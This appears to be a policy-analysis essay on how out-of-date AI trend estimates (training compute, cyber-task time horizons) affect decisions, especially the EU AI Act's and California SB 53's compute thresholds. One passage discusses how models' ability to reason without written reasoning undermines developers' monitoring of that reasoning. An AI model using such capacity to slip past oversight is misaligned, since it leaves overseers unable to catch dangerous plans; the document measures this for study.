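A related review suggests that even a company with full access to its own data can be late in detecting a change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement 113 days after that date.

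### Watching for ceilings and missing models

All these tests depend on new models producing informative scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that progress is outpacing the evaluations built to measure it. An analyst can check whether a series has this problem by counting how many of its hardest tasks the newest model nearly always passes. Another sign is a confidence interval whose upper end rises sharply while its lower end barely moves, because the evaluation can then set only a lower limit on the model's ability.

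This check prevents a reader from mistaking a benchmark's ceiling for a slowdown in AI progress. It can miss a ceiling below 100% caused by errors in the answer key. It also doesn't show how fast capability is growing beyond the ceiling.

A series can also fail because the newest models are never added to it. An analyst can check for this by listing the leading models of the past year and counting how many have a value. For training compute, Epoch AI's published list had no estimate for any of the six main closed models after Grok 4. Its ECI data were much more current, and the version downloaded on 1 September 2026 included models released as late as 13 August.

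A low count is a warning, but it doesn't show whether growth has risen or fallen. The list also leaves out unreleased models, so a high count may be falsely reassuring.

### OpenAI's compute trend of 2018

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (about 11.5× a year), a total increase of 300,000×. Stanford's 2019 AI Index repeated the doubling time, and it became one of the best-known numbers in discussions of AI policy.

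The forecast check could have caught the problem in 2020. By OpenAI's counts, GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest system on the 2018 chart. DeepMind had announced AlphaGo Zero 31 months earlier. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training runs would have grown more than 500-fold in that time.

Policy researchers were still using the figure in January 2022, when Lohn and Musser wrote in a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. They gave the dates and argued that the trend could not last, so their statement was not out of date. Anyone who repeated the rate without the dates would have made a false claim about 2022.

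The same year, Epoch AI estimated growth of about 4× a year since 2010, a doubling time of six months. The two figures differ partly because the researchers counted different models. OpenAI tracked the largest systems, and its series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch AI treats as an outlier. A single extreme system at the end of a short series can make the whole trend steeper. A slowdown after 2018 can't fully explain the gap, because Epoch AI's series also covers the years in OpenAI's.

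The choice of rate made a large difference to forecasts. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 34 months after GPT-3 in May 2020, which is time for ten doublings at OpenAI's rate. Ten doublings from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP would put GPT-4 at 3 × 10^26, about 15 times the estimated 2 × 10^25. A regulator who relied on that rate would have expected models to pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP well before any did.

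### The British cyber series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. When AISI published the newer figure in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already substantially exceeded both trends.

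Someone updating the November level in May would have multiplied it by 1.7 using the eight-month doubling time, or by 2.4 using the newer one. Both results would have been too low, because the method divides the figure's age by the doubling time, and the doubling time was wrong.

AISI had tested whether its estimate of 4.7 months depended on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate was stable for the models AISI had already tested. The forecast could still be wrong, because this test doesn't measure how the next model will perform.

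The revision from 8 months to 4.7 months may be partly due to a change in the period covered. The newer estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If the older one started earlier, it would have included slower years. The two later models' results are harder to explain this way, because both models did better than a trend fitted only to the faster period.

These tests can't measure how much faster progress has become. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but results under it understate what the newest models can do.

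AISI also found separate evidence of progress in its tests on two simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The version AISI had tested earlier was weaker, so a list of results can be out of date even if it includes every model name.

AISI said the two models might be an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. From METR's data on software tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, which is more consistent with steady growth than with a sharp acceleration. But METR's test was close to the limit of what it could measure, so a sharp acceleration would have been hard to detect.

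The lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks has also shortened. AISI measured it at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, but its later estimate was four to seven months. A government that planned around the older figure would have expected more time before such abilities became freely available.

### Time horizons without written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of dangerous plans. The more a model can do without written reasoning, the less developers can rely on this kind of monitoring. *Think Fast* measured that ability as a time horizon, and in spring 2026 researchers forecast how it would grow. GPT-5.5, from April, had a 50% time horizon of 3 minutes without written reasoning.

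In September, a team ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks from the same study and judged that its time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, a significant acceleration. Even if the time horizon had doubled every four months since GPT-5.5's release, it would have reached only about 6 minutes by the time Astra came out.

Astra's result is hard to measure, though, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Estimates using only the 31 benchmarks with very short answers varied widely depending on how the team handled scores near the ceiling.

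| Treatment of the ceiling | Astra's estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit to the real benchmarks only | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, with a score of zero | 19 minutes |
| Leave out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered | 9 minutes |

The imaginary benchmarks stand in for long tasks, on which the team assumed Astra would score zero. One critic objected that Astra might well pass 60% of tasks that take people two to four hours, which would make the estimate too low. The team replied that Astra still failed many much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku. Both points are reasonable, and only testing Astra on real long tasks can settle the matter.

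A strict comparison of intervals wouldn't show a change, because the interval for GPT-5.5 ran from less than a minute to 62 minutes and the one for Astra, with the imaginary benchmarks included, ran from 8 minutes to an hour. The raw scores are better evidence here because they don't depend on how anyone extends the curve. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the score rose from 1% to 55%.

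Those scores make it very likely that the spring forecast started from too low a level for September, but they aren't enough to establish a new doubling time. If GPT-5.5's 3 minutes is accurate, a rise to between 15 and 40 minutes in a little over four months would mean a doubling every 36 to 57 days. That rate would be based on only two models and an assumption about tasks that nobody has run.

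## Compute thresholds in law and how they are updated

A number in a law stays in force until someone with the legal power to do so changes it, whereas the publisher of a growth estimate can correct it online the same day it goes out of date. The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's of 10^26 FLOP are especially prone to becoming outdated while still in force, and the bodies responsible for revising them have very different powers.

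### How the EU can change its number

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test for these before a model exists, so Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. Negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, when it was about a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

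Most of the Act can change only through the full legislative procedure, but the European Commission can amend the threshold itself by a delegated act, a binding rule it adopts under a power in an existing law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The delegated act then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend this period by another three months. If frontier training compute keeps growing 5× a year, it grows 1.5-fold in three months and 2.2-fold in six.

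The Act sets no timetable for the European Commission to amend the thresholds. According to the text on the Commission's *Article 51* page, it "shall" amend them "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Act doesn't define when a change becomes necessary. By contrast, the Commission has to review the Act's list of high-risk AI uses every year.

The text also doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since the same capability then takes less compute. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP affordable to more developers, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to single out the leaders. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, states that aim and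 says the Commission could change the value, add thresholds, or do both.

The rules for counting compute also affect who is covered. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry position paper, asked the Commission to stop counting the compute that developers use to generate synthetic data. Suppose a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, a quarter of it for synthetic data. Excluding that quarter lowers the count to 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model below the legal threshold even though the threshold hasn't changed.

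### The record since 2023

By the summer of 2025, people with different interests wanted a higher threshold. The industry paper asked for 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began to apply on 2 August. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported that independent experts who helped draft the risk chapters of the EU's code of practice, which tells developers how to comply, also called for an increase. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

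The industry paper proposed raising the threshold because it captured less capable models than the law was meant to cover. It also warned that a compute threshold could miss large performance gains that take relatively little compute. However, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the EU's threshold captured all the frontier models at the time.

The Commission planned to brief member states on an update at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the question separate from the wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

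In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the year's secondary legislation under the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk. LexisNexis' summary of the same list, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), includes a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. Both reports can be right because the Act has two routes to systemic-risk status, and the Commission can revise the compute presumption without revising the criteria it uses to designate individual models below the threshold.

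A review does not guarantee a change to the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

EU lawmakers then amended the Act without changing the compute threshold. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of that date still gives 10^25 FLOP. Six days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, so it began enforcement with the 2023 threshold.

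The Commission may have adopted a delegated act since the date of the consolidated text. With the normal three-month wait, an act adopted the day after the amendments took effect could have applied from the end of October. Proposals and press reports don't change the law, so a developer or official should work with 10^25 until a new figure appears in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

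### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the state legislature whether and how to update these definitions. The legislature does not have to adopt the recommendations.

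Earlier proposals gave officials more power. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also started at 10^26 operations but required a state agency to update its compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. Drafts of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final law removed that power and has the department give advice instead, which keeps legislators in control of whom the law covers but makes updates slower.

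The delay could be long even if everyone agrees. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, but the department reviews only public submissions it received before 1 June 2026, 19 months earlier. At 5× a year, frontier training compute grows about 13-fold in 19 months. The department can still consult newer evidence itself, and would have good reason to, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 eight days after submissions closed.

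Submissions are also unlikely to reveal how much compute the leading developers use, because the department asks people not to send confidential information and may publish everything it receives under the sender's name.

The department has to weigh several criteria when it makes its recommendations:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a duty to follow a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes
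- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

These criteria favour a plain number. A developer can plan around 10^26 operations, but it can't know before training whether its model will be within a tenth of the largest run in the world, because that depends on its competitors' undisclosed runs. But compute is hard for outsiders to verify, because the leading developers disclose so little about it. The revenue test is easier to check, at least for listed companies, but it doesn't identify advanced models.

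### How many models a fixed threshold captures

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds by 2028. They started with the total computing power available for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1× a year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed outside forecast (3.4×) and the growth of training compute from 2017 to 2023 (6.3×). They gave the outside forecast three times the weight and acknowledged that this was subjective.

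They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this computing power on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They assumed the largest model of each year would use between about 5% and 50% of that year's training total. They divided the rest using a pattern in Epoch AI's data, in which models ten times smaller have collectively received about a tenth as much compute. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold at the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

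| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Reading the table diagonally shows how long a higher threshold would delay the workload. The median count above 10^25 was 23 at the end of 2024. The count above 10^26 reaches 24 at the end of 2026, and the count above 10^27 reaches 27 at the end of 2028. On this forecast, a tenfold increase in the threshold delays the workload by two years, and the Commission would face the same argument again in 2028.

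Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, capturing every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. The median count was much steadier, at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that together span 6 to 35.

That steadiness follows from the assumptions. If models up to a tenth of the largest size receive a tenth of all training compute, and so on down the scale, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is approximately

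n = ln 10 / s

where s is the largest model's share of all training compute that year. The growth rate cancels out. At a share of 16%, near the middle of the assumed range, n is about 14, while a share of 5% gives 46 and a share of 50% gives 5. A regulator choosing this design is therefore betting that frontier development stays concentrated in a few companies. The real count varied more than the forecast medians do. It was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

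Kumar and Manning tested their method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell inside the 90% interval. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Erben and colleagues got far less precise results in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their projections across those dates ranged from 25 to 2,007.

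These counts differ from the number of models the AI Act covers. Some models are never offered in the EU, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model may acquire its own duties, which would raise the number covered. The counts are also cumulative, so they include models that developers have since withdrawn.

The best public count, from April 2025, is now old. It included about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The forecast matched the count at the time, since a straight line between its medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 also gives about 30 for that month. The forecast for the end of 2026 is 77, and no published count is complete enough to confirm or refute it.

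Counting the models above a threshold is easier than estimating each model's compute, since the analyst only needs to know which side of the threshold each model is on. The flagship models whose compute is undisclosed are probably all above 10^25 FLOP. Cheaper models trained to imitate them are harder to classify, and developers release many of those. The Commission is in a better position to count because developers have to notify it.

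### Four ways to set a threshold

A fixed threshold stays the same until someone amends it. A scheduled threshold comes up for review on set dates. An indexed threshold rises by a formula, for example in line with the published growth rate of training compute. A frontier-relative threshold is a set fraction of the largest training run. These designs can produce very different thresholds from the same starting point. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when that was a fifth of the largest known run.

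| Design | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 |
| Scheduled | Whatever the last review chose |
| Indexed at 4× a year | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Indexed at 5× a year | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| A fifth of the largest run, if that is still Grok 4 | 10^26 |
| A fifth of the largest run, if the largest runs kept to the trend | About 8 × 10^26 |

Either indexed threshold would now be higher than the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate. If the largest runs had stopped growing after Grok 4, the law would cover no models. Any error in the growth rate used for the index compounds every year.

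A frontier-relative threshold adjusts automatically when growth slows, but setting it requires knowing the size of the largest training run. The two estimates in the table differ by a factor of eight because that size is uncertain. A regulator could require developers to disclose it, but publishing a threshold of exactly one-fifth of the largest run would then reveal the leader's training compute to every competitor. Rounding the threshold would hide some of the detail.

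Erben and colleagues see other problems with linking the threshold directly to the frontier. Developers would find it harder to plan, and a leading company could move the threshold by disclosing information selectively. For example, if the threshold were one-tenth of the largest run, a company that announced a run of 10^28 FLOP would raise it to 10^27, which might exempt all its competitors and its own smaller models from the duties. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend among frontier models instead of a single run, because the trend would be harder to manipulate. To help developers plan, Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of each period.

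Scheduled reviews let officials consider evidence that formulas leave out. Erben and colleagues propose two reviews a year, in which the regulator would look at how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become. The regulator would have to allow for future growth at each review, since frontier compute doubles roughly every six months. They also want regulators to publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and developers need to know which rules will apply when it ends. Developers could still time their projects around the reviews. A breakthrough might also arrive just after a review, in which case regulators would use an emergency procedure.

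The study's summary recommends the two reviews a year, but its detailed analysis leans towards a permanent body that continuously assesses the threshold. Both can be done if the permanent staff prepare the reviews and can call an extra one. Staff who follow the field all year would also notice changes that a committee meeting twice a year might miss. However, a permanent body would give developers less predictability and would need experts whom regulators struggle to hire.

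For now, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which the Commission has not endorsed. That figure happens to be a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute, so if Grok 4 were still the largest training run, it would restore the December 2023 ratio between the threshold and the largest run.

### The case for raising the threshold

The argument for raising the threshold is that if it exists to identify the most advanced models, it has to rise as they advance. The AI Act supports this reading, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. But the Act covers those models because they could cause large-scale harm. It also lets the Commission designate other models with an equivalent impact, so a model can be covered even if it is behind the frontier.

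Over time, a fixed threshold captures more models that are no longer advanced. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but newer models have far surpassed it.

The claim that these older models pose little systemic risk is more doubtful. Erben and colleagues consider it likely, and millions of people have used such models for years without a catastrophe. But a developer can add new tools to an old model or train it further with little extra compute. Algorithms have also improved since 2023, so a new model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP may be much more capable than GPT-4 was. Even if the older models are fairly safe, that doesn't show that every new model trained with similar compute is.

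Supporters of raising the threshold point to the regulator's limited staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people. If 77 models exceed the threshold at the end of 2026, that is about two models per person, and by the end of 2028 it would be between four and five. Some of those people must also deal with incidents and legal procedure. A threshold of 10^26 would cover 24 models at the end of 2026, fewer than one per person.

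But the Commission doesn't have to examine every model equally. The law requires providers to assess their own models' risks, and most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Officials could read 77 notifications but study only ten models closely. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models and more capacity at the regulator. The experts who wanted a higher threshold in July 2025 also wanted a dramatic increase in the staff and resources of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A staff shortage is a better reason to set priorities than to remove a model's duties altogether.

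Finally, supporters of a higher threshold can point out that the Commission could still legally designate a dangerous model below it individually. But the same 36 people would have to notice the model and build a case, without the automatic early notice that the compute presumption provides. The Commission also gave low priority to the designation criteria in February 2026, so individual designation may not improve soon.

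### Dangerous capabilities get cheaper

The main objection to raising the threshold is that a dangerous capability is still dangerous when it is no longer new. Suppose a model trained this year can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. A model with the same ability in 2028 will be just as useful to that amateur, even if better models exist by then. It will also take less compute to train, so raising the threshold makes it more likely that such a model will fall below it.

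How quickly they meet depends on three numbers. Let m be the training compute of the first model with the capability, divided by the threshold at the time. Let a be the factor by which the compute needed for that capability falls each year, and r the factor by which the threshold rises. After t years the need has fallen to 1/a^t of its original level and the threshold is r^t times as high, so the two meet when a^t × r^t = m. Taking logarithms gives

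t = ln m / (ln a + ln r)

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues attributed a 3× yearly fall in price for open-weight models to better algorithms. If a is also 3, and the threshold is a tenth of the frontier and rises 5× a year, t is 0.85 years. A developer could then train a model with a given capability without crossing the threshold about ten months after that capability first appears. If the threshold starts at a tenth of the frontier but stays fixed, this takes about 25 months.

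So a fixed threshold also fails, but later. To keep covering one capability indefinitely, a threshold would have to fall by a factor of three each year, and it would soon capture hundreds of harmless old models. Erben and colleagues therefore treat lowering the threshold as a last resort and prefer to deal with the spread of old capabilities by other legal means.

They also argue that society adapts, because other AI models help defend against the risk or institutions become more resilient. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since the same ability that finds a software flaw can help repair it. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where defence depends on vaccines, laboratories and hospitals that take years to build.

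The formula can also be used to estimate how much coverage is lost when the threshold is raised once. If the largest runs have kept to the trend, they now take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 400 times the EU's threshold. A capability that first appears at that size would take about 5.5 years to become trainable below 10^25 FLOP, but only 3.4 years to become trainable below 10^26. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore loses about two years of coverage, while Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that it avoids about two years of growth in workload. These figures are rough because algorithms may improve at a different rate, and a small model trained on a larger model's answers can acquire a capability much sooner.

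On these numbers, raising the threshold once to 10^26 is reasonable, because it would still cover the newest capabilities for several years. Automatically tying the threshold to the frontier is much harder to justify as the only test, because it would never cover a new capability for more than about ten months. It could work for duties that make sense only at the frontier, such as early notice and close evaluation by officials. Duties to secure a model and report serious incidents should depend on what the model can do. The EU uses one number to trigger all of these duties, which is a large part of why people disagree about where to set it.

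### How the United States updated its limits on computer exports

American officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s with exports of powerful computers. They measured a computer's speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and sorted countries into tiers. The third tier had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to send these countries computers above a certain speed, and the limit was at first lower for military customers than for civilian ones.

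| Announcement | Limit for military customers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian customers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, an average of about 1.7× a year. Ordinary business computers kept getting faster, but the government left the limits unchanged for almost four years and then raised them five times in 30 months. This uneven timing resulted from the president's discretion to change the limits whenever he saw fit, much as the Commission can amend its threshold "when necessary".

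Congress worried that the government was raising export limits on computers too fast, so a 1997 defence law required exporters to notify officials before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. The president could raise that level only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting 180 days. If the notification level needed to rise as fast as the civilian limit did on average, a 180-day wait left it too low by a factor of about 1.3. In 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

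The same waiting periods would have more effect on AI compute thresholds. Training compute that grows 5× a year increases 2.2-fold in 180 days and 1.3-fold in 60. A legislature that reviews each change to a threshold would therefore need to finish within about two months to keep the error no larger than the old computer rule allowed in six. The EU's normal objection period is three months.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials had weak evidence for some of these decisions. In 1998 it reviewed the limits announced in 1995, for which the government had relied on a Stanford University study. The study concluded that these computers were too widely available to control, but it lacked empirical support for that conclusion and hadn't assessed how countries of concern might use the machines for military purposes. In 2000 the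 GAO found that the government's justifications for further increases still didn't properly address the effect on national security.

This criticism also applies to compute thresholds. A count of models shows how much work a threshold creates, but not how dangerous the models exempted by a higher threshold would be. A regulator needs evidence on both, and most of the published research on the EU threshold is about the workload.

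By 2000 the measure was failing because buyers could link many ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that did the work of a controlled machine. The GAO reported that experts in industry and government considered MTOPS outdated. The government kept it until April 2006, then switched to "adjusted peak performance", which counts only calculations with numbers of 64 bits or longer and gives more weight to processors designed for scientific work. The new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops has no fixed equivalent in MTOPS, because two computers with the same MTOPS rating could score differently on the new measure.

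Laws may need a measure other than training compute, since developers now get large capability gains from methods that add little to it. In the EU, the Commission could respond without new legislation, because Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it use delegated acts to supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators as well as to change the compute threshold. The California Department of Technology could recommend a different measure, but only the legislature could adopt it.

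## How current an estimate must be for a given decision

An estimate is current enough for a decision if a newer one wouldn't change the decision. A five-year-old figure can be current enough when the decision is clear-cut, while even a five-week-old one can be too old when the decision is close.

Officials have to apply the test before they see the fresher figure. They can estimate how far the quantity has probably moved since the data date, allow for error in the growth rate, and check whether any value in the resulting range would change their decision. If none would, the old figure will do. Otherwise, they have to decide whether an update is worth the effort.

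### What an update is worth

Economists call the benefit of updating an estimate the "value of information". It is the expected loss from acting on the old figure minus the expected loss from acting after learning the new one.

Suppose a safety institute can either build a secure test laboratory this year for £10 million or wait. If models acquire a certain dangerous skill within the year and the laboratory isn't ready, the harm comes to £60 million. The institute's old trend estimate implies a 10% chance that models will acquire the skill in that time. The expected harm from waiting is therefore £6 million, less than the cost of building, so the institute waits.

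Now suppose a new evaluation would show for certain whether the skill will arrive this year. The institute would build the laboratory if the skill were coming, which has a one in ten chance, and otherwise wait. Its average cost would fall to £1 million, so the evaluation is worth up to £5 million.

Real evaluations are sometimes wrong. If this one detects 80% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, it raises an alarm 17% of the time and misses a true case 2% of the time. The average cost is then £1.7 million for laboratories plus £1.2 million for harm, and the evaluation is worth £3.1 million. If the false alarm rate is instead 38%, the average for Epoch AI's acceleration detector in simulations, the evaluation is worth about £0.6 million. An institute that would have to pay £1 million for it should then keep the old figure, even though a new one might change its decision.

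If the harm were only £8 million, the institute would wait even if it knew the skill was coming, so no evaluation would be worth anything.

Few officials can reliably value harm in money, but they can still calculate the probability at which they would switch, which here is £10 million divided by £60 million, or about 17%. The institute then needs only evidence of whether the chance is above or below 17%, not a precise forecast.

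### When a measurement isn't enough

A response such as building a laboratory or writing a rule takes time to put in place. If L is the lag, as before, and R is this time, the response starts to work L + R after the data date. The decision therefore needs a forecast for that later date, however accurate the measurement is.

If officials base a safety rule on six-month-old data and the rule takes 18 months to come into force, they need an estimate for 24 months after the data date. The table shows how much each quantity grows over those 24 months, and over the 18 months that would remain if the data came from the day of the decision.

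| Quantity | Growth with same-day data (18 months) | Growth with six-month-old data (24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, at 5× a year | 11× | 25× |
| Training cost, at 3.5× a year | 6.5× | 12× |
| Chip performance per dollar, at 1.49× a year | 1.8× | 2.2× |
| Time horizon, doubling every four months | 23× | 64× |

Even with fully current data, the drafters would have to anticipate an elevenfold rise in training compute. The growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6× a year compounds to 16× to 36× over 24 months if the trend holds.

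Cutting a month from R helps as much as cutting a month from L, and R is often longer. A ministry with an 18-month process and a six-month lag would gain as much from shortening the process by a third as from eliminating the lag. It could also set the threshold last. If the rule takes 18 months but officials choose the threshold three months before it applies, R for the threshold is only three months, and training compute grows 1.5-fold in that time instead of elevenfold over the full 18 months.

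Rules also have to last. If legislators first review this one three years after it takes effect, its number has to suit training compute ranging from 25 to 3,125 times the level at the data date, and it is hard to think of a number that would suit that whole range.

### Three decisions compared

When a government considers restricting a model with dangerous cyber skills, L and R can both be a matter of days. US officials restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and for that they needed a test of the version customers were using, with the same safeguards. They could act on rough evidence because they were able to lift the restrictions later. With an open-weight model, people keep the copies they have downloaded even if officials later restrict it, so the evidence has to exist before the release.

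Creating the legal power to restrict a model takes much longer than using it, so a government does need a forecast when deciding whether to create it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert on its panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. The action against Fable 5, two days after the survey closed, doesn't count as such a restriction because the model had already been released. A legislature that needs two years to create such a power, and thinks the experts are roughly right, has good reason to start now.

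Electricity planners have the opposite problem, because power lines and power stations take years to build. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's hyperscale data centres, those with at least 100 megawatts of capacity, totalled 36 gigawatts in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the same panel's median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That implies growth of about 17% a year, so a year-old level is too low by a factor of only 1.17.

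Future capacity is far less certain than current capacity. The IEA's projections for 2030 run from 62 to 108 gigawatts, a gap larger than all the capacity installed in 2024. Measuring this year's capacity more precisely would hardly narrow that range. A planner would do better to build for the low figure and secure land and permits for the rest. A regional grid operator, though, may get a gigawatt of new demand from a single site, so it needs up-to-date data on connection requests more than any global trend.

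Legal thresholds fall in between. Suppose the European Commission's evaluators could study 40 models closely. Kumar and Manning's 2025 forecast for the end of 2026 was 51 to 119 models above 10^25 FLOP, all of it above 40, so a newer count is unlikely to change the conclusion that the evaluators can't study every model. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the forecast would be 12 to 38 models at the end of 2026, which the evaluators could manage, and 27 to 81 at the end of 2027. The 2027 range includes 40, so an official who wants the new threshold to last through that year should get a better estimate before choosing it.

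### The argument for faster updating

The argument's first premise is that public decisions depend on these figures, which is plainly true of compute thresholds, export controls and preparations for new capabilities.

For an outdated estimate to matter, the figure must also change enough during an ordinary delay to change the right decision. Training compute and time horizons change that fast, but chip performance per dollar and electricity demand usually don't.

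Someone must then be able to produce newer figures in time for the decision and for less than they are worth. This is easy for benchmark scores but often impossible for the training compute of closed models. Publishing estimates more often wouldn't solve that problem, though disclosure by developers would help.

Finally, decision-makers have to act on what they learn, and this is the weakest part of the argument. The Commission was preparing to brief member states on an updated threshold in September 2025, but the threshold was still 10^25 when enforcement began almost a year later. Fresher data would probably have made no difference, because the delay was in R.

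So the argument is strong in the cases of testing new models and legally required compute reports, but it supports faster procedures at least as much as faster statistics.

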